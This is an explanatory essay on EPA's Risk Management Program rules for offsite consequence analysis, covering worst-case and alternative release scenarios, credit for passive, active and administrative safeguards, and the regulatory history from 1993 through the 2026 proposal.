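For a flammable substance, the operator assumes that the vapour forms a cloud and explodes. The endpoint is a blast pressure of 1 pound per square inch (psi) above normal. That is enough to shatter windows and partly demolish houses, and the flying glass and debris can cause serious injuries. The formula compares the cloud with an equivalent charge of TNT:

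D = 0.0081 × ∛(0.1 × Q × H ÷ 4,680)

D is the distance in miles, Q is the quantity in the cloud in pounds, and H is the heat the substance gives off when it burns, in kilojoules per kilogram. H for TNT is 4,680. The 0.1 means 10% of the vapour contributes to the blast. For a tank of 50,000 pounds of propane, with an H of 46,333, the distance is 0.3 miles.

That distance is a tenth of the open-site distance for the chlorine cylinder, even though 25 times as much material is involved. Distances for flammables also grow slowly because they scale with the cube root of the quantity, so doubling the distance would take eight times as much propane. EPA therefore suggests that operators run the calculation for each process with flammable substances, in case the process qualifies for Program 1.

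Under the original 1996 rules, the operator had to assume that the entire contents of the tank went into the cloud, so a dike made no difference. EPA changed this in May 1999. For a substance that is liquid at ordinary temperatures, the operator now counts only the vapour that comes off the pool in the first ten minutes. The same applies to a flammable gas that is liquid only because it is cold, if a passive system would hold it in a pool more than 1 cm deep. The operator must still count the total quantity for flammable gases stored under pressure, as most propane is.

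If 20,000 pounds of ethyl ether, a very volatile solvent, spilled from a tank without a dike, it would spread over 13,800 square feet and evaporate at about 2,100 pounds per minute. Practically all of it would be in the air within ten minutes, and the worst-case distance would be 0.2 miles. If a dike held the ether to a tenth of that area, only about 2,100 pounds would evaporate in ten minutes, and the distance would fall to 0.09 miles, or about 480 feet. With a house 800 feet from the tank, the process could be in Program 1 only if it had the dike.

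An operator could easily miss this change, because the guidance chapter on flammable explosions dates from April 1999, a month before the amendment, and tells operators to count the total quantity. EPA's web page for the guidance, *RMP Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis*, still offers that version. Following it would make the distance too long, which is at least an error on the safe side.

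### The alternative release scenario

For Program 2 and 3 processes, operators also need one alternative release scenario for each listed toxic substance and one to represent all their flammables. Section 68.28 of the rules, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a scenario that is more likely than the worst case and reaches an endpoint offsite, unless no such scenario exists. It lists candidates such as a split hose, a leaking weld, an overfilled tank or a dropped container.

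These scenarios use milder assumptions than the worst case. Operators use typical weather for their site, and EPA's tables assume twice the worst-case wind speed and less stable air. Operators may assume that 3% of a flammable cloud contributes to the blast instead of 10%. They may also count active mitigation, provided the system could withstand the event that caused the release and would still work afterwards.

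EPA's *Active mitigation systems (e.g., scrubbers) and alternative release scenarios* applies this to a wastewater plant. The operator had a scrubber, which draws contaminated air through a liquid that absorbs the chlorine, and said it was designed to keep any release from reaching the endpoint offsite. EPA replied that the scrubber could not count in the worst case but could count in the alternative scenario if it would survive the accident. Even if no scenario reached anyone offsite, the operator would still have to analyse and document one. When choosing that scenario, the operator must consider its accident history and the failures identified in its hazard review.

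Suppose the waterworks installs a scrubber that removes 90% of the chlorine. An operator can't simply choose such a figure, and has to take it from test data, the manufacturer's specifications or past experience. The formula is:

reduced release rate = (1 − fraction removed) × QR

EPA lets operators take the worst-case release as the starting point for the alternative scenario and then apply their active systems to it. The scrubber cuts the release from 200 pounds per minute to 20. (This leaves out the building factor, because the scrubber's fans pull air out of the room.)

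| One-ton chlorine cylinder | Release rate (pounds per minute) | Distance, open site (miles) | Distance, obstructed site (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, outdoors | 200 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Worst case, in a building | 110 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Alternative scenario, no scrubber | 200 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Alternative scenario, with scrubber | 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Worst case with scrubber (EPA does not allow this) | 20 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

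On an open site, changing the weather and using the alternative-scenario table shortens the distance from 3.0 to 0.6 miles without the scrubber. Including the scrubber shortens it further, to 0.2 miles.

The last row shows the effect of EPA's rule against counting active systems in the worst case. If the nearest house were 1.5 miles away on an open site, it would be in range with the building alone, because the worst-case distance would be 2.2 miles. Counting the scrubber would reduce that distance to 1.0 mile, which would put the house out of range, and the process could move to Program 1. Under the actual rule, the process stays in Program 2 or 3, and the scrubber appears in the plan without affecting the level of duty.

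An automatic shut-off valve can have the same effect as the scrubber. Suppose a pipe from the cylinder breaks and chlorine escapes at 200 pounds per minute until a valve closes one minute later. The operator divides the 200 pounds that escaped by ten minutes, which again gives 20 pounds per minute. The operator has to be able to justify the closing time. The valve must also be located where it can stop the leak. A valve on the pipe could not stop a leak from a crack in the cylinder.

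Some active systems take time to start, so the operator has to consider the release both before and after they start. In EPA's example, hydrogen fluoride leaks at 660 pounds per minute until water sprays cut the rate by 90%, to 66 pounds per minute. The operator has to work out which stage of the release reaches farther, so a slow start can cancel much of the system's benefit.

### How accurate the distances are

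The distances in EPA's tables are usually overestimates, but EPA warns that a release could travel farther if the process is very hot or at high pressure, or in unusual weather such as a temperature inversion.

The guidance compares its tables with ALOHA and with WHAZAN, a World Bank system, using the same assumptions in each:

| Release | EPA tables (miles) | ALOHA (miles) | WHAZAN (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
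| Worst case: 10,000 pounds of ethylene oxide, open site | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Worst case: 20,000 pounds of acrylonitrile, no dike, obstructed site | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Alternative: chlorine at 500 pounds per minute, obstructed site | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Alternative: allyl alcohol pool, open site | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

In both worst cases, EPA's tables give the longest distance, as a cautious method should. For acrylonitrile the difference is nearly threefold, almost as large as the effect of the dike in the earlier example. Operators may choose their model, so an operator on an obstructed site with a house 2 miles away could fail the Program 1 test with EPA's tables and pass it with ALOHA, without building anything. The guidance suggests another method to operators who think its tables overstate the consequences.

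The chlorine result is more worrying, because the endpoint is at least seven times as far away in the other two models as in EPA's table. EPA says its tables for particular chemicals, including chlorine, give shorter distances than its general tables because they use more realistic assumptions. The comparison with the other models is for an alternative scenario, which doesn't affect the Program level. But the worst-case chlorine distances also come from a chemical-specific table, and the guidance doesn't compare that table with other models. The 3.0 miles for the waterworks may therefore have less of a safety margin than the acrylonitrile figures.

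The tables are also coarse. On an open site, the row for 250 pounds of acrylonitrile per minute gives 4.1 miles and the next row, for 500, gives 5.8. Operators may interpolate between rows, but don't have to. The shortest distance an operator can report from the toxic tables is 0.1 miles (528 feet), so a process with a house 400 feet away can't qualify with those tables, however little would escape.

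The estimates are least certain at long distances. The tables stop at 25 miles, but most of the data from experiments and accidents are for distances well under 10 miles. Wind and terrain are unlikely to stay the same over a longer path, so EPA describes anything beyond about 6 to 10 miles as a very coarse estimate. This matters little for Program 1, because most sites have people living within 6 miles, and their duties are usually the same whether the calculated distance is 14 or 20 miles.

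EPA "strongly urges" communities and companies not to base emergency plans on worst-case distances or other very long distances. The weather assumed in the worst case is rare and seldom lasts, and the modelling is least reliable for the largest releases. For the chlorine cylinder on an open site, the worst-case circle has a radius of 3.0 miles and covers about 28 square miles, while the circle for the alternative scenario without a scrubber covers about one square mile. A fire chief who planned around the larger circle might spend the first hour moving people in little danger instead of helping those closest to the leak.

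EPA recommends alternative scenarios as a more reasonable basis for planning. It considers worst-case distances useful mainly for comparing sites, so that local officials can decide which need attention first. Program 1 operators don't have to prepare an alternative scenario, however, so for those processes the worst-case distance may be the only one the fire service has.

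## What counts as passive, active and administrative

An operator can shorten its worst-case distance with a dike but not with a scrubber, so it matters which category a safeguard falls into. EPA's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions*, a copy of the rules with amendments up to 2004, has these definitions in section 68.3:

- *Mitigation* covers activities, technologies and equipment that capture or control a substance "upon loss of containment", to limit the exposure of people or the environment.
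- *Passive mitigation* is equipment, devices or technologies that work "without human, mechanical, or other energy input".
- *Active mitigation* is equipment, devices or technologies that need such input.
- *Administrative controls* are "written procedural mechanisms used for hazard control".

A thicker tank wall needs no energy, but it isn't mitigation, because it does nothing after the chemical escapes. Administrative controls aren't mitigation either, and they affect an earlier step in the calculation. A written limit on filling changes how much the operator assumes will escape, while a dike changes how fast the spilled liquid gets into the air.

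In its first draft, in 1993, EPA told operators to assume that both passive and active systems would fail. In 1995 it proposed counting passive systems, such as dikes, catch basins, drains and enclosures. It also considered letting each state or local agency that runs the program decide whether to count them, which would have meant more work for the agencies and different methods in different places. The final rule lets operators count passive systems everywhere.

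### A barrier also has to survive the accident

Paragraph 68.25(h) lets an operator count a passive system in the worst case only if the system can withstand the event that triggers the release and still work as intended. EPA sets nearly the same condition for active systems in the alternative scenario. Whether a system is passive is therefore a separate question from whether it would survive the event. A sheet-metal shed is passive, but an operator can't count it if the explosion that splits the tank would also flatten the shed. A water pump in a concrete bunker is active, even though it might survive the same explosion.

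The 1995 proposal was more specific than the final wording about what a barrier must withstand. EPA listed fires, explosions, floods, hurricanes and earthquakes, and recognised that some threaten only certain regions. It suggested that operators could certify that their barriers met local design standards for natural disasters, but the final wording has no such test. In its 1996 explanation, EPA described the triggering event as something like an earthquake, storm or explosion that makes a vessel or pipe fail.

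This condition is hard to apply because whether a dike would survive depends on why the tank emptied, and the worst case has no stated cause. A concrete dike will very probably hold if a weld corrodes through, but an earthquake that splits the tank may also crack the dike. EPA's examples suggest severe events, but paragraph 68.25(h) names none, so an operator has some freedom to assume an accident that its dike would survive.

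### A passive barrier can still be easy to remove

A safeguard can have three separate properties: it needs no energy or action, it would survive the accident, and it is hard for the owner to remove. They are easy to confuse because a solid concrete wall has all three. EPA's rule tests only for the first two, but the third is the one that matters for the proposal that AI rules should credit only safeguards a developer cannot simply switch off.

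A dike with a gap knocked in it for a forklift is still passive under the definition, and so is a chlorine building with its doors propped open, although neither would hold much back. Passive safeguards tend to be harder to remove than active ones, because demolishing a wall usually takes more effort than switching off a scrubber, and the damage is easier for an inspector to see. Some are still easy to remove, such as a row of sandbags that two people could carry away.

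The table compares some common safeguards. An excess-flow valve shuts when the flow through a pipe becomes too fast, such as when the pipe breaks.

| Safeguard | What has to happen for it to work | Does it count in the worst case? | How the owner could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dike | Nothing | Yes, if it would survive | Cut a gap in it |
| Dike with a drain valve | Someone must have closed the valve | Yes, but the operator assumes that the valve fails | Leave the valve open |
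| Building | Nothing, if the doors are shut | Yes, if it would survive | Leave the doors open |
| Deeply buried tank | Nothing | Yes, but its pipes need a separate look | Move the chemical to a tank above ground |
| Excess-flow valve | The valve must close | No | Remove it or jam it open |
| Scrubber | Fans and pumps must run | No | Switch it off |
| High-level alarm | A sensor must detect the level and someone must respond | No | Silence it |
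| Written filling limit | Staff must obey it | Yes | Ignore it or rewrite it |

When a safeguard is removed, the rules mostly require the operator to redo the paperwork. Under paragraph 68.36(b), if a change at the site could be expected to double or halve the distance to endpoint, the operator has six months to complete a new analysis and submit a revised plan. Removing the full-height dike from the acrylonitrile tank in the earlier example would increase the distance on an open site from 1.2 to 4.1 miles, so the operator would have to revise the plan. Moving the chlorine cylinder outdoors would increase its distance only from 2.2 to 3.0 miles, so that paragraph would not apply. But if the longer distance reached a house, the process would no longer qualify for Program 1, and the operator would have to update the plan for that reason.

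A six-month deadline is reasonable when an owner demolishes a wall, but it doesn't help when staff prop a door open for an afternoon.

### Borderline cases

Rain collects inside a dike, so a dike may have a drain with a valve that staff open after a storm and are supposed to close again. In 1995 EPA said that if a passive system has a connection to the environment, such as a rainwater drain valve, the operator would have to assume that the connection fails. The dike is then treated as if it had a hole in it, and its remaining credit would depend on where the drain leads. Liquid that drains into a ditch can spread well beyond the wall and evaporate faster, while liquid that drains into a second basin is still contained.

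EPA adopted the 1995 approach in the final rule, although the worst-case provisions don't mention drain valves. That approach is the closest EPA came to testing whether someone could defeat a barrier. EPA didn't ask how often staff forget the valve or whether the site had trained them to check it.

EPA's treatment of underground tanks changed between the two documents. In 1995, the agency suggested that the soil above a tank might count as passive mitigation for liquids, to the extent that it slowed evaporation, but thought soil was unlikely to contain a gas escaping at high pressure. In its 1996 explanation, EPA went further and agreed that vessels "sufficiently buried underground are passively mitigated or prevented from failing catastrophically". The operator should instead consider the failure of the pipes connected to the tank.

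The words "prevented from failing" are hard to reconcile with the rest of the rule. Soil can mitigate a release by slowing it, but keeping a tank from bursting is prevention, and the operator gets no credit for doing that with thicker steel. One possible defence is that several feet of earth protect a tank from fire, collision and falling objects without needing maintenance. EPA didn't make that argument in its short comment on buried vessels, or say there what depth counts as "sufficiently" buried.

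A building with ventilation combines a passive safeguard with an active one. The walls need no energy, but the fans do, and the vents are openings to the outside air. Under the 1995 reasoning about drain valves, the operator should assume that the vents are open. Automatic dampers that close the vents would be active, so they couldn't restore the credit. A fan could even make the release worse than in an unventilated building. If the scrubber that treats air from a chlorine room fails while the fan keeps running, the fan blows chlorine outdoors.

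The excess-flow valve is harder to classify. EPA listed it among active systems in 1996, along with scrubbers, flares, water curtains and "fail-safe" valves. But the escaping fluid pushes the valve shut, so nobody has to act and the valve needs no outside power. An operator might well call it passive on a plain reading of "without human, mechanical, or other energy input". The fail-safe valve is an even stranger entry, since the usual kind moves to its safe position when the power goes off.

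EPA's list makes more sense if "mechanical input" includes any part that has to move during the accident. A valve can stick after years of sitting open, and nobody may notice until a pipe breaks, whereas a wall is already in place. On this reading, the main difference between passive and active safeguards is whether they have to change state during the accident, and the source of power is secondary. The definition doesn't say this outright, so an operator who knew only the definition could misclassify the excess-flow valve.

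A high-level alarm, which warns that a tank is getting too full, doesn't qualify for worst-case credit for two reasons. It needs power and somebody to respond, and it isn't mitigation because it works before the chemical has escaped. In its 2026 proposal, EPA gives alarms as an example of an active measure. The operator can still get the credit by requiring in writing that staff stop filling the tank at the level where the alarm sounds.

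### Why a written filling limit counts

Suppose a chemical plant keeps propane as a raw material in a pressurised tank that can hold 50,000 pounds. The operator cannot count a dike when calculating the worst-case distance. But if the plant's written procedures limit the contents to 25,000 pounds, EPA's blast formula gives a distance of about 1,250 feet instead of 1,570. If the nearest house is 1,400 feet away, that limit alone is enough for the process to meet the distance condition for Program 1.

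The calculation counts the filling limit even if nothing physically stops the crew from filling the tank to the top. This is an odd exception, because the same calculation ignores scrubbers and automatic valves on the grounds that they might fail.

In 1995, EPA set out three options for the quantity an operator should assume a vessel holds. The first was the most the vessel can physically hold, which would exaggerate the hazard at sites that never fill their tanks. The second was the highest amount the operator had held in the past or expected to hold. The third, which EPA preferred, was the physical maximum unless a written procedure set a lower limit. EPA didn't think past practice was enough without such a procedure, because an operator could still fill a tank that had always been half full.

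EPA's preferred option turned the written limit into a legal one. EPA explained in 1996 that an operator who exceeded the quantity in its analysis would be in violation for failing to perform a worst-case analysis, and its filed plan would also be wrong. To hold more, the operator would have to change the written limit, redo the analysis and submit a revised plan. So the operator can remove this safeguard at any time, but it has to tell EPA and, if the new worst-case distance reaches a public receptor, accept heavier duties.

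EPA gives the other two reasons in *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity*, a published answer last updated in April 2026. It says that filling limits have been reliable in the past and that giving credit for them could encourage more sites to adopt them. EPA wanted to recognise operators who had deliberately reduced their stocks for safety, for example by keeping vessels half full to leave room in an emergency.

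The claim about reliability has less support than the answer suggests. In the 1996 discussion, it is the reason most commenters gave for supporting EPA's choice, and it refers only to "many sources". EPA gave no failure rate there. A few commenters favoured one of the alternatives, pointing out that a written control can fail and that the release would then be larger than the one in the scenario. EPA didn't dispute that this could happen, but it went with the majority.

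The incentive argument seems stronger. If the operator had to assume a full tank, it would get no credit in the calculation for keeping less on hand. A smaller inventory reduces the harm from every kind of accident, including one that destroys the dike and cuts the power. The objection is that an operator could get the same reduction from a smaller tank, which can't hold more than the reduced amount. EPA's rule gives equal credit to a smaller tank and a limit on filling a larger one, although the smaller tank is much harder to undo.

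The credit has two practical limits. First, the worst case could happen at any time, so EPA requires the operator to include anything that staff might add to the vessel during an emergency or shutdown. A plant that keeps a tank half empty to receive the contents of a failing reactor must count what the reactor would send. Second, EPA notes that when a site has cut the stock in its own tanks, the largest quantity may be in a transport container that the site loads or unloads. Under the rules, a railcar connected to the plant's pipes is part of the site, so it may then be the source of the worst case.

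#### Why mechanical controls were left out

In 1995 EPA asked whether written limits were reliable enough by themselves, or whether it should also require a mechanical control, such as a device that cuts off the flow at a set level. Some commenters asked it to count mechanical controls, alone or together with written ones. EPA refused to count them when setting the quantity. It explained that a written procedure provides a backup if a mechanical control fails.

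Mechanical devices can fail, which is a good reason for a site with an automatic cut-off to have a written rule as well. But people fail too, so this doesn't justify counting the written rule without the cut-off. A tank with both protections is less likely to overfill than a tank with only one, and EPA could have required both before giving any credit. Instead, an operator with a cut-off can claim the credit by adding a sentence to its procedures, and an operator without a cut-off gets the same credit for the sentence alone.

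The best argument for this arrangement is that the legal penalty applies to the written limit, not to a device. But the penalty only works if someone can find out that the tank was too full. Section 68.39 requires the operator to record any filling limit it relied on and the effect it expected the limit to have, but not to log how full the tank was.

The credit can also remove some of the duties that would make the limit reliable. Program 2 requires refresher training and a compliance audit at least every three years, but EPA requires neither if the filling limit moves the process into Program 1. The limit still depends entirely on staff following a procedure. Unless OSHA's standard covers the process, the main reasons to train them are the general duty of safety and the risk of a violation.

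### How the 2024 amendments rank safer measures

The 2024 amendments use similar words for a different purpose. They require some operators to look for safer ways to run a process, in what EPA calls a safer technology and alternatives analysis. EPA describes four kinds of measure, which safety engineers usually prefer in this order:

1. *Inherently safer* technology or design reduces the hazard itself. The operator might use less of the chemical, replace it with a less dangerous one, use it under milder conditions or simplify the process.
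2. *Passive* measures are design features that reduce the frequency or the consequences of an accident without energy input, such as dikes, blast walls and the design of pressure vessels.
3. *Active* measures rely on energy to detect a problem and respond to it, such as alarms and gas sensors.
4. *Procedural* measures are policies and practices, such as start-up checklists and limits on how full a tank may be.

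"Passive" is broader in the safer-technology analysis than in the worst-case calculation, because it includes features that make an accident less likely. A stronger pressure vessel counts as a passive measure in the analysis, but the operator can't use it to shorten a worst-case distance.

The filling limit changes position even more. It is in the lowest category of the safer-technology analysis, below the alarms and sensors, but the operator can count the limit, and not the alarm, in the worst case. One way to reconcile these positions is to separate what the limit achieves from how the operator maintains it. Keeping less of a chemical is inherently safer, but doing so by written instruction is procedural. The worst-case calculation uses the smaller quantity, while the 2024 ranking places the limit low because it depends on a procedure.

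Refineries and chemical manufacturers must evaluate their safety options. The higher-risk sites among them, such as refineries that use hydrogen fluoride in alkylation and sites with a recent accident, must then assess whether inherently safer options are practicable and put at least one measure in place. The ranking of measures has legal force, because active and procedural measures are enough only if together they reduce risk at least as much as a passive one.

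The amendments go further than EPA's 2017 version, which required an analysis of practicability but didn't require anyone to adopt what they found.

### What the 2026 proposal would change

The 2026 proposal would keep only the first of the three steps, and only for new Program 3 processes, in any industry. EPA would treat a process as new if it started operating and became subject to the rules three years after the final rule took effect, though it has asked for other suggestions. An operator building a new plant would have to consider a dike but could decide not to build one.

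EPA's most concrete argument is cost. EPA estimates that putting measures in place would cost $168.7 million a year at a 3% discount rate. Accidents at the sites concerned caused an average of $277.6 million a year in damage that EPA could put a dollar value on. The measures would therefore have to prevent about 60% of that damage to pay for themselves, or 75% including the cost of the two earlier steps. EPA says it knows of no data suggesting that they would prevent even half.

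These figures make the requirement look expensive, but EPA didn't put a dollar value on some of the harms. There is also very little data on whether such requirements work. In 2019 EPA removed its earlier version after finding that accident rates were no lower in places with similar rules. When it looked again in 2022, it noted that New Jersey, which has such rules, had between zero and two accidents a year in the relevant industries. That is far too few to show an effect either way.

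EPA also argues that most of the 662 sites that would have to adopt measures don't have accidents, and that most accidents happen elsewhere. Between 2014 and 2023, these sites had 91 of the 335 accidents with offsite effects, or 27%, but they made up only about 6% of regulated facilities in 2023. They therefore had roughly six times as many such accidents per facility as the rest. Part of this gap exists because a recent accident is one of the ways a site gets into the group. Even so, the figures don't support the claim that EPA had picked the wrong sites.

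Hydrogen fluoride shows the same difficulty. EPA acknowledges that the chemical is lethal at 30 parts per million and that some refineries have successfully switched to alternatives, but it found estimates that modifying or replacing a unit would cost $50 million to $900 million. Six of the 43 refineries with these units accounted for 89% of the accident damage measured in dollars over the decade. EPA concludes that most of the others are managing the risk well. That may be true, but severe accidents are so rare that a dangerous refinery could go ten years without one.

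Another objection is that a safer technology can introduce new hazards, especially if the operator changes chemicals or redesigns the process. This is a good reason to be cautious about forcing substitution. The objection is weaker for a blast wall or a dike, which usually doesn't change the chemistry, and the 2024 amendments allow an operator to choose either.

EPA would rely on enforcement instead of a general requirement. It would prioritize inspecting sites that have had a release, and could then seek safer technology as part of a legal settlement or order. Sites with good safety programs would avoid the cost, but a site with a poor program might not have to consider a passive barrier until after its first accident.

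## Why EPA credits passive safeguards and not active ones

EPA's first draft of the rules, in October 1993, gave no credit for either dikes, which are passive, or scrubbers, which are active. The operator had to assume that both failed and that everything in the process escaped at once. The draft would also have given every covered site the same obligations, so the worst case determined what neighbours would learn about a site but not what its operator had to do.

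### From no credit to credit for passive systems

Hundreds of commenters told EPA that a complex plant could not lose its whole contents in an instant. Metropolitan Water District of Southern California's *Policy Principles Regarding Accidental Release of Hazardous Materials* (1994), a letter to the district's board, gives a fair idea of the complaints. The district, which kept listed chemicals at several of its sites, pointed out that a large store of chlorine can't all evaporate at once except in extreme and implausible conditions. It added that unlikely scenarios raise the cost of the rules and alarm people whom a real release would never reach, without making any site safer.

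The letter also summarises two California bills from that month. SB 1851 would have required operators to assume that all active systems failed, but not that passive ones did. EPA proposed the same distinction ten months later. AB 3263 called for the "worst credible" release instead of a worst case, along with a discussion of how likely that release was.

Commenters on the 1993 draft were split over mitigation. Some wanted passive systems to count, along with certain active systems that had backups. Others argued that past catastrophes showed that any of these systems could fail. EPA changed its position in March 1995 and kept the new one in the final rule of June 1996:

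| | Worst case | Second, less severe scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 proposal | No safeguards count | Passive systems count |
| 1995 proposal | Passive systems count if they would survive the accident | Passive and active systems count |
| 1996 rule | Same as 1995 | Same as 1995 |

EPA had already distinguished between passive and active safeguards in 1993, but for the less severe scenario. In 1995 it applied the distinction to the worst case instead.

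In the 1995 document, EPA also proposed levels of duty for the first time. Commenters had wanted credit for dikes so that the public would get more realistic information and operators would have a reason to build them. Under the new structure, the same credit could also take a process out of the prevention program. Much of the disagreement over mitigation arises because EPA uses one calculation both to inform the public, which calls for a realistic scenario, and to decide who is exempt, which calls for a pessimistic one.

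### Why the scenario has to be pessimistic

EPA made its case against active systems in separate discussions. Its 1996 discussion of mitigation gives one sentence of evidence, about accidents that destroy equipment. Its points about review, data and cost come from a discussion of how to divide Program 2 from Program 3, where some commenters wanted to use the alternative scenario or the likelihood of a release. But the reasoning applies at least as strongly to Program 1, which exempts facilities from more duties.

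EPA could justify the Program 1 exemption only if even a very bad release would reach nobody, so the calculation has to err towards overestimating how far a release would travel.

Critics replied that the public learns very little from an unrealistic worst case. Marx and Cornwell (1996), in *Defining Worst Case Releases for the EPA Risk Management Program*, tested the 1995 method on three pressurised ammonia tanks of different sizes. The largest pipe on each was three inches across. If that pipe broke, ammonia would escape from any of the tanks at about 12,300 pounds per minute, because the rate depends on the hole and the storage conditions, not on how much the tank holds. EPA's method instead divides the tank's contents by ten minutes. Marx and Cornwell chose the middle tank so that the two methods would agree. EPA's method gives half that rate for a tank half the size and double the rate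 for one twice the size. They concluded that the method would usually overstate or understate the hazard and could give the public a false picture of it.

The understatement is the more serious problem for Program 1. The small tank would empty through the broken pipe in about five minutes, so spreading the release over ten makes it look less severe. However, Marx and Cornwell expected EPA's tables to use a simple dispersion model, which gave longer distances than their own, more detailed model. That would offset some of the error. Their complaint about the large tank is less convincing, because EPA's scenario covers the failure of the tank itself, which could release ammonia much faster than a three-inch hole. EPA kept the ten-minute assumption in the final rule and called it reasonable and representative of past accidents.

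EPA also responded to the criticism that the scenario would be useless to the public. According to the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, EPA held that a fixed definition shows people the extreme case and lets them compare sites. EPA added in 1996 that the largest circle on the map would bring the most people into discussions about safety.

This answer works for Programs 2 and 3, where the alternative scenario gives the public a more realistic picture. For Program 1, the complaint about realism is mostly irrelevant, because EPA uses the worst-case scenario to decide which facilities are exempt.

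### Active equipment can fail, and so can a wall

EPA's simplest reason for not crediting active systems was that the equipment may fail. Some commenters objected in 1995 that passive barriers fail too, and asked EPA to go back to assuming that no safeguard works. EPA sided with the majority of commenters, who thought it unrealistic to assume the failure of a passive system designed and installed specifically for a catastrophe.

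That answer applies to a scrubber as well as a dike, because an engineer can design a scrubber for a catastrophe by making it large enough to absorb a whole cylinder of chlorine. EPA used almost the same argument to let operators count active systems in the alternative scenario. So the possibility of failure alone can't justify the line between passive and active systems. EPA would have needed to show that active systems fail more often or in a worse way, and it gave no failure rates for either kind.

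A few commenters asked EPA to count active systems that were unlikely to fail because they had backups. EPA replied that some accidents destroy the safeguard along with the tank, and cited explosions that had wrecked the pipes carrying water for firefighting.

Backups add little protection when the accident itself can disable all of them at once. Suppose two pumps feed a water curtain, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But suppose the pumps share a water main, and an explosion that splits the tank has a one in ten chance of breaking that main. In such an explosion, the curtain will fail about one time in ten even if the pumps are very reliable, and adding a third pump would make almost no difference.

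The fire-water example doesn't justify excluding every active system. An explosion can also flatten a dike, so EPA required passive systems to survive the event that causes the release. It could have applied the same condition to active systems, as it does in the alternative scenario. A scrubber at the far end of the site with its own generator might well survive, and a power cut would trigger a typical fail-safe valve, not disable it. EPA also used accident history selectively. It cited past accidents as evidence against active systems but didn't say what those accidents showed about dikes, even though opponents of passive credit had cited the same kind of evidence.

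The two kinds of safeguard still differ physically. A dike only has to be intact and big enough, but a scrubber also needs power, a working fan, enough fresh liquid to absorb the gas, and a sensor or a person to start it if it doesn't run all the time. An accident can therefore disable a scrubber in more ways. That is a reason to trust passive systems more on average, but a well-kept scrubber with a separate backup may be more reliable than a neglected dike with a gap in it.

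EPA's reasons for excluding all active safeguards have more to do with what a regulator can check than with the physical evidence. If checking took no effort, that evidence would support judging each safeguard on whether it would survive an accident and work, in which case some scrubbers would pass and some dikes would fail.

### What someone would have to check

EPA wrote that considering active equipment when judging risk would be inappropriate without detailed review by the site and oversight by the responsible agency. It said the likelihood of a release at a particular site depends on whether the equipment suits the job, how well the site maintains it, and how the operators and safety systems perform.

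An inspector can check most of what matters about a dike with a tape measure. Its area and height determine how much liquid it can hold, and that capacity stays the same unless somebody alters the wall. A scrubber that runs perfectly during an inspection may have no power, or nobody to start it, during an accident. To judge it, the inspector would need to look at test results, maintenance records, the power supply and staff training, and would then have to rely on the site to keep all of these up.

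Dikes need inspection too, but they can go longer between visits than scrubbers can. This matters because EPA's target in 2010 was to visit only one site in 20 each year. A dike that was sound five years ago probably still is, whereas a scrubber can deteriorate in a few months without attention. Inspection helps EPA less with the survival condition, because measuring a dike doesn't show whether it can withstand an earthquake. EPA still depends on the operator's judgement about that.

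#### Missing data and the cost of analysis

An operator could try to show by calculation that its scrubber is reliable. EPA thought this would seldom work, because the necessary data rarely exist for a particular site, especially a complex one with many workers and pieces of equipment. The operator could use the manufacturer's failure rates instead, but EPA said these would introduce an error of unknown size. A manufacturer's figure can't reflect, for example, how a particular plant maintains the device. EPA called the results of such analyses "at best, questionable".

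The same objection applies to passive systems up to a point, because EPA had no site-specific data on how often dikes fail either, and didn't ask for any. An operator decides whether a dike would survive the accident and calculates what it would do if intact, without estimating a probability. EPA avoided the data problem by assuming that a barrier designed for the accident would work. It could have assumed the same about scrubbers, but that would have been riskier because more things can stop a scrubber.

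EPA also argued that where data do exist, a defensible analysis, together with the cost of overseeing it, "could well exceed the cost of compliance with the rule". It gave no figures in that discussion. The claim is plausible for a simple Program 2 process, since a small site may spend less on procedures and training than it would on a consultant's reliability study. It is less obviously true for a large Program 3 process, whose duties cost more. But OSHA's standard covers most Program 3 processes anyway, so moving to Program 1 would save their operators relatively little compared with Program 2 operators.

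EPA could let any operator claim credit for an active safeguard, such as a scrubber, if the operator pays for the analysis to support it. EPA already allows something similar for dispersion modelling. Operators can use its tables or do their own modelling, even though EPA warned in 1995 that such models can't reliably distinguish a four-mile zone from a five-mile one. Since EPA accepts that much uncertainty about how far a release would spread, its refusal to credit scrubbers might seem too strict.

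EPA sets many of the inputs to a dispersion model, and a reviewer can run the model again. A somewhat wrong model gives a somewhat wrong distance, but if the scrubber doesn't start, the release is as large as it would have been without one.

EPA also replied that it would still have to review each analysis. Deciding case by case would resemble a permit program, which takes a lot of staff time, and companies could challenge the decisions in court. EPA had estimated in 1995 that only about 15% of the covered sites would need a state air permit anyway. Congress had also provided that no site should need such a permit solely because of section 112(r), so a system that worked like permitting would have suited the program poorly.

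Fees could solve part of this problem. According to the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, both California bills would have let local agencies charge for the cost of running the program. Agencies could use the fees to hire reviewers, if they could find people with the right skills. Charging operators is therefore a reasonable answer to EPA's point about cost, but it doesn't supply the missing data or prevent lawsuits.

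#### A credit that would remove its own maintenance

EPA could have made a stronger argument for its rule in its discussion of mitigation. If counting a scrubber moved the waterworks into Program 1, EPA would no longer require the operator to maintain its equipment, train its staff or audit itself, and those duties keep the scrubber working. Counting a written filling limit would create the same problem.

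OSHA's standard would fill this gap at many sites, but not all. EPA noted in 1996 that the law bars OSHA from regulating public bodies in states that don't run their own OSHA programs. A town waterworks in one of those states would be subject to little more than the general duty of safety.

EPA could avoid the problem by crediting active safeguards only if the operator maintains and tests them. The operator would then have some of the same duties as under Program 2, and somebody would have to check that it was meeting them.

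Of the two possible mistakes, one also does more harm. If EPA ignores a scrubber that would have worked, the operator pays for training and maintenance that the public may not have needed. If EPA counts a scrubber that then fails, the gas reaches people living near a site where EPA required no prevention program. A regulator that can't tell reliable scrubbers from unreliable ones has reason to prefer the first mistake.

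### The incentive to install active systems

When a rule gives no credit for a safeguard, operators have less reason to install it. Commenters made this point about dikes after the 1993 draft, and EPA agreed that crediting passive systems would encourage more of them. EPA accepted the same argument for written filling limits. By that logic, giving no credit for active safeguards such as scrubbers and water curtains discourages operators from installing them.

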